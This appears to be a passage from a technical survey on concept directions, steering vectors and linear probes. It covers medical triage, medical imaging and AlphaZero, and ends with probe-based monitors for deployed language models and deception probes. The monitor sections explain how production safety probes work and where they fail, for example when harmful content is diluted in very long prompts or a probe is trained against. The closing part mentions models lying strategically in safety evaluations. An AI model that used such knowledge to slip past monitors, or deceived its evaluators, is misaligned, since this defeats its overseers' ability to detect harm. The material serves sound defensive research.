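- **Directional agreement:** the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector.
- **Discriminability, d′:** the gap between the two groups' mean scores along the steering vector, divided by the standard deviation within a group.

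Higher values of either went with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

A direction found by averaging can be stable across samples and still fail when added to the model's activations. Suppose half of the pairs differ by (0.3, 1) and the other half by (0.3, −1). With enough pairs, the average approaches (0.3, 0), and fresh samples give almost the same direction. But no pair differs by that vector, so adding it moves each input by less than a third of the distance between its two versions and leaves out the second component, which varies from input to input.

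Braun's data show this kind of cancellation. A typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which is the average of all the differences, for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Lengths varied little within a behaviour, so the average cosine between a pair's difference and the steering vector must have been roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least.

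Braun compared seven prompt formats, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples. In the formats without a final answer letter, ten pairs were enough to learn a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the reference for most behaviours. Yet steering was about equally unreliable with every format, and it had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of the questions. Braun concludes that the obstacle is usually the model's representation of the behaviour, which a single constant shift approximates badly.

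The evidence is correlational and comes from one older model choosing between two answers. Larger models may not be easier to steer, since a comparison across model sizes, cited in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), found contrastive activation addition less effective in larger models.

Checking whether each pair's activation difference points in a similar direction to the average difference takes little compute and can be done before steering. With small sets, this check can overstate agreement because each difference is part of the average. Even if ten differences were pure noise, each would have a cosine of about 0.32 with their average. Comparing each difference with the average of the other nine avoids this problem.

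### Suppressing what other concepts share

A confounded direction is worse for steering than for detection in one respect, because steering adds the confound to the output. In October 2026, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, proposed using examples of other concepts to filter it out. Let μ_G be the average of all the concepts' mean activations. For each concept c, the scatter matrix S_c is the average of (a − μ_G)(a − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples, which records how far they lie from the overall mean in each direction. The method, contrastive covariance steering, then takes three steps:

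1. Compute the target's displacement, δ = μ_target − μ_G.
2. Compute A = S_target − r × (the average S_c of the other concepts), where r is a weight, and find the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are directions along which the target's examples lie far from the overall mean and the other concepts' examples do not.
3. Keep only the part of δ that lies in the space these eigenvectors span, and use it as the steering vector.

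Suppose δ is (1, 3) in the invented network from the first section, where the first activation is urgency and the second is medical topic. The urgent examples do not vary, and the other concepts have an average scatter of 20 along medical topic and none along urgency. With r and k both 1, A has the rows (1, 3) and (3, −11). Its top eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.24), so the steering vector now points mostly toward urgency.

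Xenos and colleagues introduced a confound into the training data for ten AxBench concepts by drawing about 90% of the examples from one topic. The steering score of the unfiltered direction δ fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.85. The filtered direction's score fell by 12%, to 0.543, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.07. Deleting the known topic direction gave a score of 0.583, so the filter did nearly as well without topic labels.

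With settings tuned for each concept, the method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the difference of means and 1.03 for prompting. Prompting also did better than the method on AxBench with the other two models, but worse on truthfulness, personality and emotion. Twenty-three human raters ranked five methods in the same order as the language model used to judge the outputs.

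The filter also helped in long conversations. With it, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% over 20 turns. The share fell from 36% to 10% with the difference of means and from 91% to 71% with prompting.

The scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength using the same prompts on which they reported the scores. They did this for the other methods too, but their own method also had the settings k and r. With k and r fixed in advance, it still scored 0.70 on Gemma 2. The greater obstacle for someone with one small contrastive set is that the method needs labelled examples of other concepts. Five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, but Xenos and colleagues warn that the scatter estimates become unreliable when each concept has very few examples. The method also doesn't remove a confound that appears only in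 the target concept's examples, because the other concepts' scatter doesn't reflect it.

### Weighting the examples by influence

All of these averages weight vivid and marginal examples of a concept equally. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, weight each example by an influence score, which estimates how the trained model would change if that example had counted slightly more in training. An example about giraffes scores highly if counting it more would make the model more likely to complete a sentence with a giraffe than with a cloud, while changing its other predictions little. They convert the scores to weights separately at each layer. They then rescale and shift every activation, rather than adding one vector, so that the activations of texts without the concept resemble those of the weighted examples. To reduce toxicity, they weight the toxic examples and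 change the activations in the opposite direction.

Weighting worked best for reducing toxicity, using a version that trains the adjustments at all layers together. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the share of toxic continuations fell from 34.4% to 9.5% without weights and to 1.8% with them. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, was 52% either way. But a simpler version that computes each layer's adjustment directly did badly at making a model write about everyday objects such as balloons. In a Llama model, weighting cut the share of texts about the intended object from 25% to 3%, and MMLU accuracy fell to 29%, compared with 25% for guessing.

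In the truthfulness test, with the simpler version on Gemma, the share of probability on true answers rose from 0.336 without steering to 0.396 with 32 unweighted pairs and 0.400 with 1,024. With weighting, it rose to 0.459 with 32 pairs and 0.482 with 1,024. Thirty-two pairs therefore gave most of the gain that 1,024 did, and weighting them helped more than adding 992 unweighted pairs. However, Dixon and colleagues compared the methods at one fixed strength, so the weighted version may have done better simply because it changed the activations more. They suggest comparing methods at equal text quality.

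### What a successful intervention leaves open

If adding an "urgency" direction makes a model's answers more urgent, the direction affects behaviour, but it may also represent other concepts. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) fitted difference-of-means directions for 67 behaviours in three models and scored the steered answers on all 67 (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*). Directions that worked also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so these side effects were not simply the result of disturbing the activations.

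About 64% of the variance in these effects followed one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Some side effects may be part of the behaviour itself, since a more thorough answer is usually longer. Others are harder to explain. In the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot predict this difference. Measures of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so anyone who steers a model has to check its other behaviours directly.

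Steering may also push the network into states it never reaches normally. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that activations shifted by a random vector almost surely match none that any prompt produces. This holds even for a tiny shift, because there are only countably many prompts and the activation space is continuous. The distance between steered and natural activations therefore matters more than whether they match exactly.

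*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to the activations, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Some models place the days of the week on a circle, as the first section described, so a straight push from Monday to Thursday crosses the inside of the circle, where no day lies. Steering along the curve gave outputs closer to the model's normal ones. An unusual output after a straight push may therefore reflect how the network handles an unfamiliar state rather than how it normally uses the concept.

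A more cautious test changes the activations only by as much as they differ between natural texts. For example, it might replace a calm text's component along the direction with the component from its urgent counterpart. But the rest of the vector still comes from the calm text, so the combination may be one that no text would produce.

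## Applications where expert labels are costly or sensitive

Some concepts are so rare that experts would need a long time just to find examples. Among the 79,658 queries that Řeháček and colleagues collected from the website of a Czech cancer centre, only about one in 2,800 was a clear medical emergency. An oncologist who spent half a minute on each query would need about 660 hours to check them all, and a random sample of 200 would probably contain no emergencies. The machine-written emergencies described in the first section spared the doctors this search.

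### Three scales for patient queries

The researchers and the oncologists designed three scales, each with three grades.

| Scale | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | No urgent physical problem ("I have a cough") | Contact a physician (diarrhoea six times a day after chemotherapy) | Call an ambulance (a swollen face and trouble breathing) |
| Psychological urgency | No distress | Distress without suicidal intent ("I cry every day since the diagnosis") | Suicidal intent |
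| Topic sensitivity | Administration ("Where do I go for screening?") | Illness and treatment ("What does HER2-positive mean?") | Prognosis, fertility, end of life and similar topics |

The doctors graded each query only on its explicit content. The single word "diarrhoea" gets a 0 for medical urgency, even though it could be a sign of a dangerous reaction to treatment. A calm statement that the patient no longer wants to live gets a 2 for psychological urgency.

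Řeháček and colleagues measured agreement with the doctors by quadratic-weighted kappa. The cost of a disagreement is the square of the difference between the two grades, so confusing 0 with 2 costs four times as much as confusing 0 with 1. Then

κ = 1 − (total cost) / (total cost expected by chance)

Suppose a doctor grades ten queries, giving five 0s, three 1s and two 2s. A probe matches eight of these grades but swaps a 0 with a 1, for a total squared error of 2. Shuffling the probe's grades at random would give a total squared error of 12.2 on average, so kappa is 1 − 2/12.2, or 0.84. If the probe swaps a 0 with a 2 instead, it still matches eight grades, but the total squared error rises to 8 and kappa falls to 0.34.

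The two oncologists graded 200 test queries, 90 real and 110 synthetic. The table gives kappa on the real queries. The first row compares the oncologists with each other, and the other rows compare each system with the grades the oncologists settled on after discussing their disagreements.

| Grader | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency |
|---|---|---|
| The other oncologist | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means | 0.65 | 0.81 |
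| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The two gpt-oss models are open-weight language models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Neither differed significantly from the probe on either scale, but there were too few queries to rule out differences of up to 0.18. The probe's main advantage is that it handled about 30 times as many queries per second as the smaller gpt-oss model.

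GPT-5.4's scores may be somewhat too high, because it also helped choose the test queries, favouring those it had graded confidently. The synthetic queries were easier for language models too. The two gpt-oss models scored 0.94 to 0.99 on them and 0.64 to 0.89 on the real queries, so an entirely synthetic test would have made both models look almost perfect.

### How much the best configuration owes to luck

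Řeháček and colleagues tried four embedders, three of them with four different instructions each, for a total of 13 configurations per scale. They reported the configuration with the highest kappa on the same 90 real queries used for evaluation, which they acknowledge makes the probes look better than they are. They made no such selection for the language models.

The bias is probably small for medical urgency. All six configurations with an instruction that described the scale scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while those with a general instruction or none scored between 0.21 and 0.51. Describing the concept in the instruction therefore helped a great deal and required no labels, much like appending questions to the texts, as Tillman and Mossing did.

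For psychological urgency, the reported score of 0.81 came from one embedder with a general instruction. The next-best configuration scored 0.67, and another embedder with a general instruction scored 0.09. Since the ranking of configurations has no obvious pattern, the best score could well be lower on new queries. The logs also contained almost no real queries expressing suicidal intent, so the 0.81 mostly measures how well the probe distinguishes queries that show distress from those that don't.

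### Missed emergencies and false alarms

For a triage tool, the worst error is to give an emergency a grade of 0, because grades 1 and 2 both prompt someone to act. The medical probe gave none of the 28 real emergencies a 0, although it gave four of them a 1. The smaller gpt-oss model gave eight of them a 0. On the nine real emergencies that doctors had graded themselves, the probe made no such errors and the gpt-oss model made one.

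The probe also scored 19.5% of 133 harmless real queries at 1 or higher, while the gpt-oss model raised no false alarms. At that rate, the probe would flag about 15,500 of all 79,658 queries. The true number might be lower, since the test set contains a smaller share of simple questions about navigating the website. A hospital can raise the probe's threshold to reduce false alarms, though this increases misses. It cannot do this with a language model that outputs only grades.

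Twenty-eight emergencies are too few to show that the probe is safe. A probe that misses 10% of emergencies would still catch all 28 about one time in twenty. GPT-5.4 also picked these 28 from the logs, so the test may lack emergencies described in unusual wording, which are the ones a probe is most likely to miss.

### Why topic sensitivity failed

The same method did much worse on topic sensitivity, with a kappa of 0.49. The researchers could not match these examples by topic. A writer can make a query about swelling more urgent without changing the topic, but making a question about parking more sensitive requires changing the topic.

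None of the sensitive examples had a matched partner. For 82% of them, the researchers subtracted the average of all the administrative queries instead, so the direction mostly points from administration to medicine. It can distinguish a question about parking from one about a tumour marker, but it is poor at distinguishing a question about a tumour marker from one about dying.

Two further results support this explanation. The topic of a query accounted for 81% of the variance in sensitivity scores, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for psychological urgency. Changing a query's grade moved its score 3.7 and 6.2 times as far as paraphrasing it did on the two urgency scales, but only 1.9 times as far on topic sensitivity.

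The scale was also unclear at first. The two doctors disagreed about the sensitivity of 101 of the 200 queries, and 100 of these disagreements were about whether a physical emergency counts as a sensitive topic. They then agreed to give a 2 only to queries with lasting emotional weight. Having two people grade a few dozen queries would have revealed this problem before anyone generated training data.

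### Medical images

Expert labels for scans can cost even more, because a specialist may have to outline each lesion pixel by pixel. In 2018, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from such images. For the most severe grade, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant sign. For the mild grade, the scores revealed the mistake about aneurysms described in the first section. The study showed that a doctor could make sense of the scores, but it did not show how reliable the underlying CAVs were.

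Later results suggest that medical CAVs trained on small sets can be weak. In *Translating theory into practice*, Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023) fitted CAVs to expert-annotated images of the retina and of skin. Each retinal sign had at least 45 positive examples. On average across three networks, the CAVs correctly classified only 64% of test images for the retinal signs and 69% for the skin concepts.

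CAVs for the same finding can also differ between collections. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They fitted linear classifiers to 250 chest X-rays with a finding and 250 without it, using two public collections, NIH and CheXpert. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), the cosine between a CAV from one collection and a CAV from the other averaged 0.10. Averaging several CAVs within each collection before comparing them raised the cosine to 0.41. Random vectors had cosines within about 0.03 of zero.

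Maksudov and colleagues take this as evidence that the concept carries over between collections. The improvement from averaging shows that much of the disagreement was sampling noise. Two CAVs from the same collection had an average cosine of 0.27 for NIH and 0.22 for CheXpert. Dividing the 0.10 between collections by the geometric mean of these numbers corrects for the noise and gives about 0.42, close to the 0.41 for averaged CAVs. The noise-free cosine may be higher, because the wide spread of the within-collection cosines suggests that they include comparisons of CAVs with themselves. Even so, the two collections seem to define somewhat different directions. One possible reason is that two different programs extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and may have assigned labels differently.

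The researchers then added each averaged CAV to an X-ray's compressed form, rebuilt the image and compared the changed pixels with a box drawn around the finding. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the NIH direction scored 0.36 for an enlarged heart, compared with 0.29 for an existing method. For atelectasis it scored 0.04, compared with 0.10, and for small nodules the overlap was practically zero. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder does not rebuild small features accurately enough. If so, the activations lack the information, and better labels would not help.

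### Making pairs from a few annotated scans

We can create matched pairs of scans by copying lesions. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, started from retinal scans in which experts had outlined the lesions. The method has three steps:

1. Take a healthy scan as the background.
2. Make a positive example by cutting lesions out of annotated scans and pasting them onto the background.
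3. Make a negative example by pasting patches of healthy tissue from other scans onto the same background in the same places.

Both images contain cut edges and mismatched colours, so the classifier cannot use these to tell the images apart. The researchers paste only one type of lesion at a time, which also separates lesions that usually occur together.

The CAVs were trained on 128 pairs per concept and tested on pairs built from other annotated scans. Accuracy was close to chance when each positive example contained lesions from only one annotated scan, much better with lesions from five scans, and better still with ten. However, an image with ten patients' lesions shows an unusually diseased eye, and a direction that detects it may miss the few tiny lesions of early disease.

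Corbetta and colleagues used the CAVs to train a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, with a penalty that kept its activations close to the concept directions. This made the classifier less dependent on artificial markers added to the training images. Accuracy, with healthy and diseased eyes weighted equally, rose only from 57.2% to 58.3% on average across five collections from other sources, and fell from 96.8% to 94.7% on the original collection. Linear-classifier CAVs gave the most reliable protection against the markers, whereas the difference of means usually worked better in the experiments of Pahde and colleagues. However, Pahde and colleagues penalised a network for responding to an unwanted concept, rather than encouraging it to represent a wanted one as Corbetta and colleagues did.

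### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in the same space, so the cosine between the vectors for a photograph and the word "tattoo" can serve as a label without anyone annotating the photograph. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), Janizek, Xu and colleagues used such labels to investigate OpenFlamingo, a model that answers questions about images. They labelled a set of skin photographs for about 20,000 common English words plus medical terms, and fitted a direction in OpenFlamingo's activations for each word. They then measured how a small step along each direction changed the probability that the model would call a lesion malignant.

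The words "tattoo" and "purpura", which means bleeding under the skin, were among those that raised this probability most. The photographs that scored highest for these words mostly showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy, rather than tattoos or purpura. To test whether the model relied on the ink, Janizek and colleagues drew dots resembling the ink on artificial images of plain skin, and the probability of "malignant" rose. When the prompt included example cases, this effect remained for dark skin but disappeared for light skin. They also found that another version of the model rated lesions as less dangerous when the background was a face or scalp, which could lead to missed cancers.

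In this study, CLIP's free labels were good enough to detect a shortcut but not to identify what it was. In tests with planted concepts, the method worked for six of eight pairs of features and failed for the two that depended on position in the image (left versus right and top versus bottom). It most clearly outperformed correlating CLIP's labels with the model's answers when a misleading feature's relation to the correct answer had changed since training. In those cases, the method got the direction of the feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the correlation.

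Free labels were much less accurate for tumours. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) asked vision-language models trained on mammograms and chest CT scans to detect features such as spiky margins. The average AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, and no method can fit a useful direction to such labels. The difference from the skin study makes sense because ink is easy to see and common in ordinary photographs, whereas these medical models learned from whole scans and their reports, which may include little detail about the edge of an individual tumour.

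Ma and Gilhuijs used a few expert labels to train concept bottleneck models, which predict a tumour's features and then diagnose it from those predictions alone. They tested the models with annotations for 10% of the training patients, roughly 60 to 70 people. Adding prior knowledge of how often each feature occurs in benign and malignant tumours raised the average AUROC for the features from 0.62 to 0.74 for breast masses, from 0.65 to 0.79 for breast calcifications and from 0.60 to 0.64 for lung nodules.

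The 10% understates the labelling effort, because Ma and Gilhuijs calculated those frequencies from the annotations of all the training patients. But rough frequencies from radiologists' general knowledge gave much of the benefit. For breast masses, with at most 20% of patients annotated, the average AUROC was 0.59 without prior knowledge, 0.68 with the rough frequencies and 0.72 with the calculated ones.

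Because the prior knowledge includes which features go with malignancy, the model could also score well by predicting spiky margins whenever a tumour looks malignant for any reason. Measuring AUROC among malignant tumours alone would show whether it had learned to recognise the margins themselves.

### Who has to see the data

Small labelled sets cost less to produce but can still contain private information. Even forty messages from cancer patients may be too sensitive to show to an outside labeller or send to another company's language model. Řeháček and colleagues had an agreement with the hospital and approval from its ethics board. They used a language model on their own computers to remove identifying details from the queries before any outside service received them.

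Synthetic rewrites reduce the exposure further. Fitting the direction for psychological urgency required no real suicidal messages. But the rewrites started from real queries, so they may retain details of the originals. Someone also still has to read real cases to check the probe on them.

The choice of embedder affects privacy every time the probe runs. The best configuration for medical urgency used Google's embedder, so the hospital would have to send every patient's query to Google. An open-weight embedder scored slightly lower, 0.62 instead of 0.65, but the hospital could run it itself and keep the queries in-house. For psychological urgency, the best configuration used an open-weight embedder.

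Concept scores can also leak information about the patients whose data trained a network. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a person's record was in the training data, which could reveal that the person had a disease. Lucieri and colleagues tried these attacks on networks that classify skin lesions and retinal scans, with and without access to concept explanations.

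In the easier version of the test, the images outside the training data came from a different collection. Attacks on the retinal networks using only the predicted diagnoses were right 71% of the time. Adding concept scores raised this by 9%, and adding maps of where each concept appeared raised it by 24%. Concept explanations made the networks up to 16% more vulnerable than ordinary heat maps of important pixels did. But an attack could succeed here just by recognising which collection an image came from. The attacks barely worked with any kind of explanation when both groups of images came from the same source, a setup Lucieri and colleagues consider more realistic.

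A common defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the network. It does not protect the concept examples, because researchers fit the CAVs afterwards, without noise. In some of the easier tests, it made the attacks more successful. It also lowered the CAVs' average accuracy from 72% to 68%.

Small contrastive sets make this privacy gap more serious. Suppose a hospital publishes a difference of means based on ten real urgent messages. Someone who has the negative examples and nine of the ten messages can calculate the activations of the tenth, then check whether a patient's message produces the same vector. With a thousand messages, the attacker would need the other 999. If all the examples are synthetic, the calculation recovers only the activations of an invented message.

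### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Experts are also scarce outside medicine. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its activations, including king safety and piece mobility. They needed no expert labels because conventional chess programs contain formulas for these concepts and can label any number of positions. Linear probes predicted many of the concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from the board itself. McGrath and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts.

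Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, measured how many chess positions are needed to learn a vector for a concept. They looked for a vector with few nonzero entries along which every positive example scores at least as high as every negative one. For concepts about which pieces are on the board, vectors learned from about ten positions were often nearly as accurate as those learned from the full training set. With the full set, the condition held on new positions 99% of the time for these concepts, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish.

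Adding a small amount of a strategic theme's direction to AlphaZero's activations helped it find more of the right moves in that theme's 100 puzzles. Directions that were more accurate on new positions helped more.

To find concepts that humans may not know, Schut and colleagues took contrastive examples from AlphaZero's search. AlphaZero examines many continuations before it moves, and they used the one it selected as the positive example and weaker ones as negatives. They kept a concept only if its best examples helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose the same moves as the later version in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

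Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. Together they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards, though one of them improved by only one puzzle out of 16. The overall improvement is encouraging, but the new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than playing strength.

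### When cheap labels are enough

Cheap labels work only if the network already represents the concept. AlphaZero has to keep track of its pieces to play well, which is probably why ten labelled positions were often enough. The X-ray autoencoder seems to lose small nodules, and no set of labels can recover them. How well a network represents a concept can also depend on how we run it. With the same urgent and calm examples, one embedder's kappa for medical urgency was 0.34 without an instruction and 0.61 with one that described the scale. After a poor first result, it is therefore worth trying another instruction, layer or network before paying for more labels.

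Whoever makes the examples must also be able to change the concept while keeping everything else the same. This was possible for medical urgency, and for retinal lesions once the examples included healthy patches in the same places. It was not possible for topic sensitivity, and hundreds of machine-labelled examples did not make up for the lack of matched pairs. When matching is impossible, an ordinary classifier trained on expert labels for many topics is probably the better choice.

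Experts still have to check the result on real cases not used in the fitting. In the oncology project, the language model's own grades would have overstated the kappa for topic sensitivity by 0.15. In the skin study, someone had to look at the photographs to see that "tattoo" referred to ink. Such checks are often missing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed clinicians' evaluations of AI explanations and excluded 90 papers because no health professional had assessed the explanations. It found promising results for concept-based explanations among the 51 studies it kept, but described the research as methodologically fragile.

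The number of real cases needed depends on which error matters. Two oncologists spent perhaps two hours each grading 200 queries, and that sample was enough for a rough estimate of overall agreement. To show with 95% confidence that a probe misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, a hospital would need to test it on at least 59 real emergencies, and the probe would have to catch them all. At the rate in the cancer centre's logs, the hospital would have to search about 168,000 queries to find that many.

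## Monitors for deployed language models

Developers of language models may have no real examples of the behaviour they most want to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note that researchers lack examples of highly capable misaligned models, whose lies would matter most. Developers therefore often have to work with small sets of invented or staged examples.

Probes also cost less to run than a second language model. A monitor has to process every conversation, so using a model as capable as the deployed one could double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations that the deployed model computes anyway. For a layer with 8,192 activations, a linear probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion.

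### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built a monitor for conversations in which a mistake by the AI could cause significant harm. They trained it entirely on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o. The first messages relied too heavily on telltale words, so they had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea and a school composting project losing volunteers, and then write a message for each situation in varied tones, lengths and languages. They dropped messages with ambiguous stakes and those whose wording revealed the label.

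Some of the confound remained. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

The probe, reading one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, had an average AUROC of 0.916 on six datasets unlike its training data. Asking the same Llama model about the stakes worked better (the paper gives the AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another). With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor 55%. The probe needed about a millionth of the computation of even an 8-billion-parameter monitor.

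The section on learning curves described how much 32 real examples improved this probe. With enough real examples, the probe outperformed the prompted Llama model, though McKenzie and colleagues did not give the language-model monitors the same examples to learn from. Starting from the synthetic data still helped with 256 real examples. When they trained on less synthetic data, the simplest probe, which averages the activations over all tokens, did better than the probes that learn how to weight the tokens.

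GPT-4o labelled both the training messages and the test conversations, so the probe may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes. Human annotators mostly agreed with the labels, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Half of the conversations in those tests were high-stakes. Dangerous conversations may be far rarer in real use, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a service handles a million conversations and one in 10,000 is positive. A probe that catches 43% of positives with a 1% false-alarm rate then gives:

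| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 43 |
| Negative | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only one alarm in 234 is correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged conversation would need about 167 hours to find 43 real cases. Even if the probe caught all 100 positives with the same number of false alarms, only one alarm in 101 would be correct.

A second monitor that reads only the flagged conversations can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false alarms, about 39 real cases and 100 false alarms remain. The second monitor can be an expensive language model because it reads only 1% of the traffic. But it may dismiss fewer false alarms than its usual error rate suggests, because the flagged negatives are the ones that look most like real cases.

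With the probe alone, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.004% for half of the alarms to be right. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a developer would need about 70,000 negative conversations with no false alarms. Ordinary traffic can supply these conversations, and people can check the few alarms by hand. A few dozen examples may therefore be enough to fit the direction but not to set the threshold.

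### Probes in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage monitor of this kind, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of every layer while Claude writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

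The training data were synthetic exchanges labelled by a version of Claude fine-tuned for the task. The probe used about a quarter of the data prepared for Anthropic's language-model classifiers, and more data did not improve it.

Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the reply token by token. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for the shared opening toward 50%. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm on its own, and then weight each position's loss in proportion to exp(average score). If three positions have average scores of −2, −2 and 3, the last gets 99% of the weight, so the probe can learn to give the harmless opening a low score. Each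 step improved detection, and using both worked best.

In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read everything. Errors overlapped less between the probe and a language-model classifier than between two such classifiers, so averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores was more accurate than using either alone. But if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct.

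Google's monitor uses a different kind of probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main training set had 3,175 prompts: 1,928 in a set of short attack requests selected and labelled by security experts, 1,206 ordinary prompts, and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They used another 8,766 prompts to set the threshold and choose the best of 100 training runs. This took far more labelling than a few dozen contrastive examples would.

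The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so a request can include several whole code repositories. Suppose 500 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt are harmful and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.997, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one ten-token stretch in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by accident, a prompt with 90,000 independent stretches has a 59% chance of raising a false alarm.

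The table shows how several probes dealt with this. The attention probes pass each token's activations through a small neural network and learn how much weight to give each token.

| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
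| Attention, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The last two rows show two solutions to the problem. Adding long prompts to the training data worked well, but training took 22 times as much compute. Taking the highest ten-token average worked nearly as well with only short training prompts.

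The linear probes may have been at a disadvantage. On a separate group of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that their own linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached about 0.95. They suspect the gap arose because they had tuned their training settings for larger probes. Better training would not fix the averaging problem, though, which comes from the arithmetic of taking a mean.

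Harmful requests in this field resemble legitimate ones, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened, and no probe was best on every kind of prompt. The researchers conclude that reliable detection requires both a suitable pooling method and varied training data. Their chosen probe came close to the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

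A developer with a working probe may also want to use its score in training to discourage the unwanted behaviour. Fel and colleagues found that when training could lower the score by changing the activations directly, the original probe became much less accurate, even though the behaviour itself declined. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept in most of their experiments, so it is worth keeping the labelled examples and refitting the probe after each round of training.

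### Deception

A deception probe has to detect something about the model's own state, because a lie may not be visible in the text the way a high-stakes conversation or a cyberattack request is.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted linear probes for deception to contrastive pairs that differ in an instruction. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses the same approach with 306 pairs. Both examples in a pair contain the same true statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", so neither contains a lie. The statement follows an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person in the positive example and an honest person in the negative one. The learned direction represents how the activations change after an instruction to be dishonest, and the method works only if they change in a similar way when the model actually lies.

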